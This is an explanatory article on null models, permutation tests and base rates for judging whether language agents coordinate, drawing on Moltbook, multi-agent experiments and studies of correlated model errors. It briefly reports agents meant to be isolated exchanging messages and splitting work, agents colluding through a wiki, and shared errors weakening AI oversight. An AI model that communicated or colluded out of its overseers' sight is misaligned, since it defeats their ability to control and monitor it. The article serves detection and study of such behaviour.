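# Null models and base rates for claims that language agents coordinate

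## What a claim of coordination says, and what else could explain the data

A language agent is a large language model that acts over many steps, through tools or posts, with its own prompt and memory. People now run such agents in large numbers, often where the agents can read one another's output. When many agents say or do the same thing, they may be working together, or they may be near-copies of one another reacting alike to the same material. Null models and base rates are statistical tools for telling these cases apart.

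The best-known case is Moltbook, a website like Reddit where AI agents post in topic communities, comment and vote while humans watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, and Meta agreed to buy it in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers. Owners typically give an agent some simple personality traits and then direct it to join, according to Fortune (2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 active agents by 6 October 2026. The excitement was mostly around the launch, when about 124,000 agents were active in a week. Weekly active agents have since fallen to less than a tenth of that number.

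Posts on Moltbook looked alike almost from the start. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, in which 6,159 active agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. About a third of the messages were exact duplicates, and about 9.4% contained the phrase "my human", an agent's term for its owner. About 68% of the distinct messages contained a word related to identity and self, from a broad list that includes "think" and "being". Agents also founded a religion about crustaceans, wrote manifestos against humanity and seemed to be inventing a private language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Elon Musk took all this for the beginning of the singularity. What would show that these agents were acting together?

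### Four different claims

"Acting together" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

Two agents can produce similar outputs without communicating. Suppose that agents A and B run on separate computers and have never had any contact. Asked to introduce itself on a forum, each writes a similar paragraph about forgetting everything between sessions.

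One agent influences another when its output causes the other to act differently. Suppose A posts a trick for keeping shorter notes, and B reads the post and reorganises its own notes. If A had posted something else, B's notes would look different. A need not know that B exists, and influence need not make the two more alike, since B might read A's post and argue the opposite.

Coordination requires the agents' actions to depend on one another in a way that manages a shared task or choice, so influence alone is not enough. Suppose agents A and B find two faults in the same program. A announces that it will repair the first, and B therefore repairs the second. Their outputs have almost nothing in common, so a search for similar behaviour would miss this coordination.

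Intent to coordinate is about what an agent aims to do. If A writes in its working notes that it will split the repairs with B so that both finish sooner, and then proposes the split, its notes and proposal are evidence of intent. Coordination can happen without intent, as when A and B each follow their operator's rule to take the next unclaimed fault in a queue. Intent can also fail to produce coordination. A may post its proposal where B never reads it, so experiments have to distinguish signalling from listening.

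Research on human social media has not kept these claims separate. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 125 papers and found working definitions that included exceptional similarity between users, actions within minutes of one another, and shared intent. Their own framework consists of actors, actions and intent, and they grant that an observer usually has to infer the intent from the actions. One definition they collected is a "surprising lack of independence". Identical paragraphs are surprising when two strangers write them, but may not be when two copies of one model do. Mannocci and colleagues complain that the field still has no well-defined null models, meaning no agreed account of how uncoordinated behaviour would look.

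### What else could produce the pattern

Suppose two agents, A and B, behave alike more often than independent agents would. What A does may change what B does. Or a third factor, C, may affect both agents while neither affects the other, which makes C a common cause.

A file that both agents read every morning could play this part. On half of the mornings the file suggests writing about one's owner, and each agent then uses the phrase "my human" with probability 0.8. On the other mornings the probability is 0.1. The agents never see each other's posts. Each uses the phrase on 45% of days, so if they were independent, both would use it on 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of days. In fact both use it on

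0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 32.5%

of days. The whole surplus comes from the file. If one looks only at mornings with the suggestion, both agents use the phrase 64% of the time, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8, so the correlation vanishes once C is held fixed. An experimenter could also rewrite A's posts by hand, and B's would stay as they were.

Moltbook has a real instruction file of this kind, which an agent installs from a link sent by its owner in order to join (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). The file includes a recurring task to fetch another page from Moltbook every four or more hours and follow it. This is common input, material that reaches many agents and influences them in the same way. Holtz thought that "my human" had apparently emerged as a cultural norm on the site. Li found the phrase in the instruction file, which suggested that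 agents share something they had helped their human with. The file may not account for every use, since an assistant model might well write "my human" unprompted. But a claim that agents developed the phrase as a norm among themselves needs evidence that the file does not explain.

The underlying model can also be a common cause, because agents that run on the same or similarly trained models share tendencies (a shared prior). Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blogger's early tour of the site, pointed out that Reddit is a prime source of training data and that most of the agents were the same AI. Willison told the New York Times that the bots "just play out science fiction scenarios" from their training. The Astral Codex Ten blogger also asked his own copy of Claude, Anthropic's model, to take part, and its comments were much like the others. That fits a shared prior, but it is weak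 evidence because the agent could read what others had written on the site, so imitation would also explain the similarity.

In a clearer test, *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had copies of the same model play games against each other. Two copies tended to converge on the same focal action, the option that stands out, when the payoff rewarded matching. When it rewarded choosing differently, they were still more likely to make the same choice, whereas coordinating agents would have chosen differently. Agreement that persists even when it lowers the agents' payoffs therefore suggests a shared prior.

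Apparent coordination can also come from operators, the people or organisations that configure agents and can direct them. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz's account of the site's exposed database, reported about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. At the time, the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. Li found four accounts that had written 32% of the comments. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and Li infers that one operator ran all four from a script. But each account's comments varied more than an ordinary account's did (mean similarity 0.157, against a baseline of 0.258), so a test for similar text would have missed them. Li allows that this variation could mean several operators, or one who deliberately varied the prompts.

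It is harder to say how much of the activity on Moltbook was directed by humans. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so Li measured how irregularly each author posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 55% had a ratio above 1, which Li counted as human-influenced. These labels are inferred from timing alone, and the main check on them is weak because the paper contradicts itself about the result. The check uses a 44-hour outage in early February, after which every agent needed new credentials. Li writes in one passage that the irregular accounts returned first, because the regular ones had to wait for their owners, but in another that the regular ones resumed first, because they needed no manual reconfiguration.

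Platform mechanics can make agents act alike without anyone intending it. Moltbook's feed can rank posts by score, so agents that look at it in the same hour will see many of the same posts. Holtz warns that what looks like social exchange can be many agents reacting separately to the same visible posts, and the shallow threads in his data suggest a good deal of this. De Marzo and colleagues report that every new agent joins the community m/general by default, which could help explain why it received 67.8% of the posts in Holtz's sample. And if a few hundred owners install the software on the same evening with the same four-hour cycle, their agents will keep posting at nearly the same times.

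The feed is an awkward case because it consists of other agents' posts. If B and D both answer a post by A, A has influenced both of them. But A's post is the common cause of the resemblance between their answers, so the resemblance is not evidence that B and D influenced each other.

Chance alone can produce an apparent gain from coordination. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) shows roughly how large such a gain can be on benchmark tasks. The study compared agent set-ups that it treats as equivalent, in two runs with different random seeds. One run produced a gap of 18 percentage points, which the other did not reproduce. When the two runs were pooled, giving 200 paired results, the gaps shrank to between 2.5 and 7.5 points. None was statistically significant, but the data were still compatible with a gap of up to about 15 points. On these figures, a five-point gain after adding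 a coordination scheme is weak evidence that the scheme helped.

### A small example with numbers

Ten agents share a chat, and each has to pick one of five times for a daily report. Six pick noon. Did they pick the same time because of the chat?

The number of agents that pick noon is a *statistic*, a number that an analyst computes from the data. To judge whether 6 is high, the analyst needs to know what the number would be without the claimed effect. A *null model* is a procedure that generates data without that effect while keeping other features of the data. The simplest one here has ten agents choose independently, with the same chance of picking each of the five times. Six or more agents pick noon in about 0.6% of repetitions. This is the *p-value*, the probability, under the null model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. (It assumes that the analyst had chosen to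 look at noon beforehand. If a cluster at any of the five times would have counted, the p-value is 3.2%.) By the usual convention, a p-value below 5% is significant, so the chat seems to have had an effect.

Language models may not pick times evenly. To check, the analyst runs 100 copies of the agent with the same prompt and no chat, and 50 of them pick noon. That 50% is a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome when the claimed cause is absent. If each agent has a one in two chance of picking noon, instead of one in five, then six or more agents out of ten pick noon in 38% of repetitions, so the same ten choices are no longer evidence of coordination.

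With a p-value of 38%, the count is too weak to show whether the chat had an effect, and one agent may well have followed another. Nor is 38% the probability that the agents chose independently. If all ten agents had picked noon, the p-value would be about 0.1%, and the analyst could reject the idea that they behaved like ten isolated copies. But they might have picked noon because the chat opened with a notice about lunch, which no isolated copy saw. Rejecting a null model rules out only the explanations built into it, so the test would not rule out the notice.

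Agents do sometimes coordinate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and divided up work among themselves. A baseline can help show which claims of coordination are true only if comparing the data with it could either support a claim or count against it.

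The one-in-five null model fails this requirement because it would regularly produce false positives. Five noons out of ten are already significant under it, but isolated copies that each pick noon half the time reach five or more in 62% of groups. A baseline can also make coordination impossible to detect. If 95 of the 100 isolated copies had picked noon, ten such copies would be unanimous 60% of the time without any contact, and a group that had openly agreed on noon in the chat would look no different. Even ten noons out of ten could not reveal coordination, so the analyst would have to measure something else or give the agents a choice on which isolated copies give more varied answers.

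## How to choose a null model

The one-in-five null model gave false positives because it left out a preference for noon that the agents had before they entered the chat. A good null model removes the claimed interaction and keeps everything else that could produce the pattern.

Much of the practical advice on choosing a null model comes from biologists, who have argued about null models since the 1970s. Gotelli (2001) points out in *Research frontiers in null model analysis* that a null model can contain as much structure as the data warrant, as long as it leaves out the mechanism that the researcher is testing. Colwell and Winkler (1984) warned in *A null model for null models in biogeography* that such tests compare data only with "patterns generated by a particular model of the world", not with randomness as such (quoted in McClain, 2007).

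Species counts on islands illustrate the rule. Islands usually have fewer species per genus than mainlands. Chance alone would lower the ratio, because islands have fewer species and a small random sample of species contains fewer per genus, but ecologists took the lower ratio as a sign that closely related species compete and drive one another out. In 1929 the botanist Maillefer drew species from a shuffled deck of cards to find out how many genera a small community would have by chance. According to Gotelli, later comparisons found that islands have slightly *more* species per genus than random draws of the same size, the opposite of what competition predicts.

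### From the claim to the shuffle

The analyst should start by writing down the claim, stating the behaviour and how one agent influences another. For example, "Agents copy the report format they see in their own chat room" is specific enough to test, while "The agents are coordinating" is too vague.

Hobson, Silk and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with vague questions in *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis*. Their example is an imaginary animal called the burbil, which has a red or an orange nose. One team of researchers asks whether burbils associate by nose colour. It keeps the observed network, shuffles the nose colours among the animals, and finds that burbils with the same nose colour associate more than they do in the shuffled data. Another team asks whether burbils associate "at random". It compares the same network with random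 networks of the same size and finds that the animals differ in their total association about as much as they do in the random networks, but it cannot say what it has learned.

The analyst next chooses a statistic that should be larger if the claim is true. It has to fit the claim; text similarity, for instance, would be a poor measure of whether agents divide up work. The analyst should also choose the statistic before looking at the data, because a pattern that suggested a hypothesis cannot be used to test it fairly. Someone who noticed an odd phrase in a forum's first week could count how often it appears in the second week's posts.

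The third step is to list what the null model must keep. Farine and Whitehead (2015), in *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis*, do this by adding a "given" clause to the null hypothesis, such as that males do not prefer other males, *given* how gregarious each sex is. For the chat rooms, the null hypothesis might be that agents in the same room are no more likely to use the same format than agents in different rooms, given each agent's model and prompt. The null model should also exclude impossible data. Hobson and colleagues warn against shuffles that pair an animal with one that died before it was born. Similarly, a shuffle of forum data should not have an agent replying to posts in February if it joined in March.

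Finally, the analyst chooses what to shuffle or rerun. With recorded data, one can shuffle labels, swap links in a reply graph (a network with arrows from each agent to those it has replied to), or shuffle times and partners, as *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) does with a number-guessing game. Researchers who control the agents can also run them again. They can run isolated copies, as in the noon example (an *isolated-copy baseline*), or change one part of how the agents interact. For example, *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) randomised agents' partners but kept the schedule of who took part.

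### The permutation test

A *permutation test* compares a statistic with the values it takes after the data have been shuffled many times. It works as follows:

1. Compute the statistic on the real data.
2. Shuffle the labels, leaving everything on the list of things to keep in place.
3. Compute the statistic on the shuffled data, in exactly the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffles. Farine (2017), in *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis*, recommends at least 1,000.
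5. Count b, the number of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data, and calculate

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

The ones are there because the real data count as one of the arrangements. Suppose B is 999. If the null hypothesis is true, the real arrangement is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to thousandth. It has a 5% chance of ranking in the top 50, which is when p is 0.05 or less.

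According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), many programs report b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number at least as extreme as the real result. This understates p by about 1/B and can give a p-value of zero, which makes no sense because the real arrangement is itself one of the possible shuffles. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) correctly gives 1/5,001, or about 0.0002, as its smallest possible p-value with 5,000 shuffles, and explains that a p-value at this minimum means only that no shuffle was as extreme as the real result.

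Shuffling the labels more times cannot make up for having very few runs. If three runs have a communication channel and three do not, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 5%.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) studied the edit logs of a wiki that AI agents had used as a message board. The test statistic was the number of pairs of edits made close together in time, on the same page, by two different agents. But the program had already removed every pair by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs counted. Shuffling the names assigned both edits in some pairs to the same agent, which lowered the count. None of the 2,000 shuffles matched the real count, so p came out at 1/2,001, as it would have for almost any set of edits. Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the number of pairs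 by different agents equaled the total number of pairs.

The corrected test kept pairs by a single agent and left out the busiest pages. The result was again significant, but in the opposite direction. Of the 27,162 pairs, 88.55% came from different agents, a smaller share than in the shuffled data, because agents often made several edits in a row. Murtuza recommends using a two-sided test, which counts departures from the null in either direction, and stating plainly which direction the data took. The result is still poor evidence against coordination, because the agents were openly relaying messages to one another and this statistic did not measure that.

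A null model also needs a rule for rare cases in which the score is undefined. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) divides the density of agreement within groups of agents by the density between groups. If no agents agree, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so the study sets the score to 1, which cannot count as evidence of factions. It applies the same rule to the real and the shuffled data.

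### When labels can be swapped

The argument about ranks works only if the labels are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them would not change the probability of the data if the null hypothesis were true.

Twenty agents write reports in two chat rooms, ten in each. In room X, eight agents present their results as a table and two as a list. In room Y, two use a table and eight use a list. The claim is that agents copy the format they see in their room. The statistic is the absolute difference between the rooms in the number of tables, which is 8 − 2 = 6 here.

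A loose null model shuffles the 20 formats among all 20 agents. The rooms then differ by six or more in only 2.3% of shuffles, so the result is significant. But the agents run on two different models, M and N, which the rooms did not share equally:

| | Tables in room X | Tables in room Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on model M | 7 of 8 | 1 of 2 |
| Agents on model N | 1 of 2 | 1 of 8 |

Overall, eight of the ten M agents chose a table, compared with two of the ten N agents. If M tends to produce tables, the formats of an M agent and an N agent are not exchangeable, even if no agent read another's report. A stricter null model shuffles formats only among agents running the same language model. Under this null model, the rooms differ by six or more in 17% of shuffles, so the observed difference is no longer significant.

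That does not rule out copying, as in the noon example. But the stricter test could have found an effect. If nine agents in room X and one in room Y had chosen tables, with the same totals for each model, the p-value would have been 1.6%. The stricter test also does not control for every confounder. If an operator had given the agents in room X a template containing a table, even two M agents in different rooms would not be exchangeable.

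A hidden grouping in the data can make a permutation test find false links too often. In *Common permutation methods in animal social network analysis*, Hart, Weiss and colleagues (2022) simulated animals that belonged to one of two hidden cliques. Clique membership affected both how strongly an animal was connected and the value of some trait, but connections and trait had no direct effect on each other. A test that shuffled the animals' labels still found a link in 13.3% of simulations, when it should have found one in 5%. An ordinary regression did about as badly, at 13.7%. Agents that share a hidden operator or template could produce the same error. Hart and colleagues conclude that permutation tests have no special ability to handle dependent data, and that building a statistical model of the dependence often works better.

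Shuffling larger units sometimes solves the problem of dependent choices. Two agents that play a game together respond to each other, so their choices are not separately exchangeable. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of cooperation between pairs of language models, averages the two agents' choices and shuffles the labels of whole runs. Because it makes 13 comparisons, it also uses Holm's correction, which requires smaller p-values when there are more tests.

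### Too loose or too strict

The loose null model in the chat-room example preserved too little of the data's structure, and researchers who use such a model will eventually find coordination where there is none. Ecologists call a null model's built-in tendency to produce false positives (type I errors) the *Jack Horner effect*.

A null model can also preserve too much of the data's structure. Suppose that the analyst shuffles formats only among agents in the same room. Room X then has eight tables after every shuffle and room Y has two, so the difference is always six and p is always 1. The test would give this result even if we knew that every agent was copying its neighbour. Colwell and Winkler named this problem the *Narcissus effect*. The null model contains the effect that it should exclude, so the data look unremarkable in comparison and the test gives a false negative (type II error).

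The term "null model" came out of a long dispute about birds. In 1975 Jared Diamond published a study of the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea, that used "assembly rules" based largely on competition to explain which species lived together on an island. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 that nobody had worked out what the pattern would look like without competition. Their null model shuffled a table of which species lived on which islands, but kept the number of islands each species occupied and the number of species on each island.

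Competition may have helped to produce the totals. If a rival has driven a species off most islands, the species' low total partly reflects competition, and a null model that keeps the total keeps some of that effect. But a null model that drops the totals ignores differences that competition didn't cause, such as the size of the islands and how well the birds fly.

After 25 years of these "baroque exchanges", Gotelli reported an analysis of many data sets in which most communities showed non-random patterns consistent with Diamond's model, though the strength varied between groups of species. Whether competition caused those patterns was still unresolved. He concluded that no single null model is correct, and that researchers should test each one on artificial data before trusting it. They can measure how often it finds a pattern in random data and how often it misses a pattern planted in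 the data. A decade later, Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) still listed such tests among the field's challenges.

A null model can usually keep each agent's language model fixed, because the operator chooses it before the agent interacts with others. Keeping each agent's topics fixed is riskier. If agents pick up topics from one another, a null model that keeps those topics also keeps some of the influence that the test is meant to detect. But if the topics come from the agents' prompts, ignoring topics will make agents with similar prompts look as if they were influencing one another. When the analyst doesn't know which is true, it makes sense to run the test with and without fixed topics and report both results.

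### What students of animal networks found

Biologists who study animal societies work from incomplete sightings, and animals seen together may only be visiting the same waterhole. Farine showed how much the choice of shuffle can matter with such data. He simulated a population in which females had stronger social bonds than males, then deleted 20% of the sightings of females to mimic their being harder to spot. The difference between the sexes was no longer significant in an ordinary regression (p = 0.299).

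Shuffling the animals' sexes within the finished network did not recover the difference between the sexes (p = 0.85), because the missing sightings of females had already distorted the network. Farine then swapped animals between observed groups in the raw sightings, keeping the number of times each animal appeared and the size of each group the same. Every shuffled data set therefore had the same shortage of females as the real one, and the test correctly detected the difference (p < 0.01). A scraper that misses some agents' posts more often than others' could distort a reply graph in the same way.

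*Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data* (Farine and Carter, 2021) reported a serious flaw in shuffling the raw observations, which had seemed to be the right method four years earlier. In its simulations, a trait had no effect on how sociable animals were, yet the raw-data test found an effect in 26% of cases instead of 5%. Swapping sightings destroys all social structure, including friendships that have nothing to do with the trait. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that animals mix at random, which hardly anyone believed, and the researcher mistakes this for evidence about the trait.

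Shuffling labels in the finished network had a false-positive rate of 4.8% in the same simulation, but the rate rose to 88.4% when animals with a high value of the trait preferred crowded sites. Farine and Carter propose shuffling twice. They first shuffle the raw data to estimate how sociable each animal would be by chance, and subtract the median of those estimates from the animal's observed value. They then shuffle the differences among the animals. With this method, the false-positive rate was 4.7% when there was no effect and 10.8% when there was a preference for crowded sites, and the test still found 89.7% of real effects.

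Double shuffling does not always prevent false positives. When the simulation included the preference for crowded sites, the method gave a false positive in 67% of cases for betweenness, a measure of how often an animal lies on the shortest path between two others. Farine and Carter think that their simulation exaggerated this figure.

Restricting the shuffles to similar animals works only if each class has enough animals to swap. Dividing 40 animals by two ages and two locations leaves an average of ten per class, and adding further conditions soon leaves too few. Sorting agents by model, prompt and posting schedule would shrink the classes just as quickly.

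Farine and Carter also recommend a check that works well for agents. The analyst gives every individual a random, meaningless trait, runs the whole analysis, and repeats this many times. If far more than 5% of the results are significant, something is wrong with the test. They also favour using several null models, as Farine did in an earlier guide. In the chat-room example, the two p-values together show that the rooms differ and that the agents' models could explain why.

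### Matching the null model to the claim

| Claim | Statistic | Suitable null model | What a rejection shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact makes agents agree | Share of agents that give the most common answer | Isolated-copy baseline | Agents agree more in the shared setting than copies do alone | That they influenced one another, since they may all have read a notice that the copies never saw |
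| Agents copy others in their group | Difference between groups in how often agents make a given choice | Shuffle choices among agents with the same model and prompt | The choice varies with the group in a way that model and prompt do not explain | That copying is the reason, since each group may have its own input |
| Agents reply to those who reply to them | Reciprocity, the share of arrows in the reply graph that are returned | Rewire the graph, keeping each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links | Agents return replies more often than their numbers of links would lead one to expect | That a reply changed what its recipient did next |
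| Agents react quickly to one another's posts | Number of posts within a minute of another agent's post | Shift each agent's posts in time, keeping the gaps between them | Agents' posts fall close together more often than their separate rhythms explain | That one post prompted another, since a shared schedule could align them |
| A channel helps agents divide up a task | Share of subtasks that exactly one agent does | Assign runs to "channel" or "no channel" at random, then shuffle those labels between runs | The channel changed how the agents divided the work | Which messages mattered, or whether the agents intended to coordinate |

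## How often agents agree when they have never interacted

In the noon example, an isolated-copy baseline gave the base rate of a single answer. The same type of baseline can also show how often any two agents would agree without contact.

### Running isolated copies

The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the setting. Use the same model version, prompts, tools and starting files as in the group, and the same temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words).
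2. Give each copy its own separate environment. If the group had a forum, give each copy an empty one, because deleting the forum would also change the prompt.
3. Decide what counts as the same answer before reading any. For a file name this could be identical text, and for a story the same plot.
4. Run many copies and record the share p_i that give each answer i.

Two independent copies both give answer i with probability p_i × p_i. Adding this up over all the answers gives the *match probability*:

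P(match) = Σ p_i²

If two copies each choose among three names with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they match with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

Squaring the observed shares overstates the match probability when there are few runs, because it pairs each run with itself. Ten runs with ten different answers would give 10%, although no two runs matched. It is better to count pairs of different runs. If m_j of the n runs gave answer j, the estimate is

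Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / n(n − 1).

In a mixed population, each kind of agent has its own probabilities. If an agent on model M gives answer i with probability p_i and an agent on model N gives it with probability q_i, the two match with probability Σ p_i q_i. Suppose that M has the probabilities above and N has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the same three names. Two N agents match 38% of the time, but an M agent and an N agent match only 26% of the time. A group of 20 M agents and 10 N agents contains 190 pairs on M, 45 pairs on N and 200 mixed pairs, so the expected share of matching pairs is

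(190 × 0.46 + 45 × 0.38 + 200 × 0.26) / 435 = 36%.

An analyst who ran only isolated copies of M would expect 46% agreement and might conclude that the agents were avoiding one another's choices. Agents with different prompts need the same treatment as agents on different models.

These formulas assume that separate runs are independent once the prompt is fixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, the deviations of its answers from their average had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, close to the zero expected under independence. But independence holds only within a single prompt, so the match probability has to be calculated separately for each one. If every copy answers "red" to one prompt and "blue" to another, copies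 given the same prompt always match, but pooling the answers to both prompts would give a match probability of 50%.

A baseline is also more precise when it includes more copies. If 60% of 100 copies choose a name, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points, compared with about 15 for ten copies. Even a large baseline works best for an agent's early choices, because an agent that has spent an hour in a shared repository has seen files that no isolated copy saw.

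### Eighteen branches with one name

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to build a game together. In an early version, 18 of the 30 agents each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop".

Thirty agents make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. The 18 agents that agreed make 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs, so at least 35% of pairs matched. Anthropic does not give the other 12 names. If those 12 agents also agreed with one another, they would add 66 pairs and bring the total to 50%.

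Whether 35% is a great deal of agreement depends on how often an isolated copy picks this branch name, which Anthropic doesn't report. A null model in which all of the endless possible names are equally likely would make 35% look high, but it would be wrong for the same reason as the one-in-five model in the noon example.

Suppose an agent that has never interacted with the others picks this name 60% of the time. Then the expected count is 18 out of 30, exactly as observed, and the expected number of matching pairs on this name is 0.6² × 435, or about 157, slightly more than the 153 observed. A count of 22 or more would occur in 9.4% of groups. The probability first falls below 5% at 23 or more, where it is 4.4%.

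A low count could also be surprising. Agents that share a repository have a reason to use different branch names, so if they had read one another's plans and coordinated well, fewer of them would probably have chosen "mvp-game-loop" than the baseline predicts. Twelve or fewer would choose it by chance in only 2.1% of groups.

The 60% is invented, and a low enough figure would change the conclusion. If isolated copies chose the name 40% of the time, a count of 18 or more would have a probability of 2.1%. The count is significant at the 5% level only if the base rate is below about 43%. A few dozen isolated runs would probably have given a rough estimate of the base rate.

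Anthropic presents the branch name as an example of conformity among copies. The timing supports this reading, because the agents all came online at once and many of them may have chosen a name before there was anything to read.

Two more of Anthropic's examples are similar. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. The runs probably had no contact, and if so, the repeated title points to a shared prior. Another group of agents had to build something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, yet those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The proportion is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the two categories may have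 been picked out after the results were in.

### How alike models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between isolated models on a much larger scale in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, collected 50 responses to each request from every model, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. To compare two responses, they turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

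When a single model answered the same request more than once, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

These similarity scores need a baseline too. Random pairs of responses had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than answers to two unrelated requests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* warns that the random pairs only indicate the scale and are not a matched baseline.

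Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter null model from pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share in the stricter null model. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same request, but the models also repeat ideas.

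When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 617 of the 750 responses each settled on one metaphor, and 85.1% of those compared time to a river. Two such responses drawn at random would both use the river about 72% of the time (0.851²). If two agents on a forum both call time a river, that is almost no evidence that one has read the other's posts.

Nobody knows whether people would do much better, since the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid human writers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

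They also found that small changes to a prompt can change the base rate. Across twelve topics, the most common idea made up 48% of classifiable responses. That share fell to about 34% when the prompt told the model to be a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. A baseline run with a slightly different prompt could therefore be badly wrong.

### How alike their mistakes are

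Two accurate models will agree on most factual questions simply because both are right. For this reason, many studies look at errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where questions had more options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

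Two models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on Helm. Accurate models also agreed more with one another, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

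The observed agreement is the cross-model match probability, Σ p_i q_i, averaged over the questions. The chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions, it is

0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1) / 3 = 81.3%.

If two models agree on 88% of questions and independent models would agree on 81.3%, κ is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. A κ of zero means that the two models agree no more than independent models would.

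Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. κ was higher for more capable models. These models never communicated, so a positive κ alone does not show influence. It can arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others, which the chance term does not account for.

Researchers disagree about whether using several developers' models makes errors more independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. To see what such a difference is worth, they used a standard formula. If two models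 wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%, so mixing model families removes only a small part of the shared error. In the actual data, the improvement was even smaller, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it disappeared with a second type of classifier.

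Two other studies found no benefit from mixing model families alone. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where models judged other models' answers, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a weaker open-weight one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs after controlling for capability. Similar capability can apparently matter more than a shared developer. An analyst who studies a forum with agents from five companies therefore can't assume that the agents are independent, and should measure the match probability for each pair of models.

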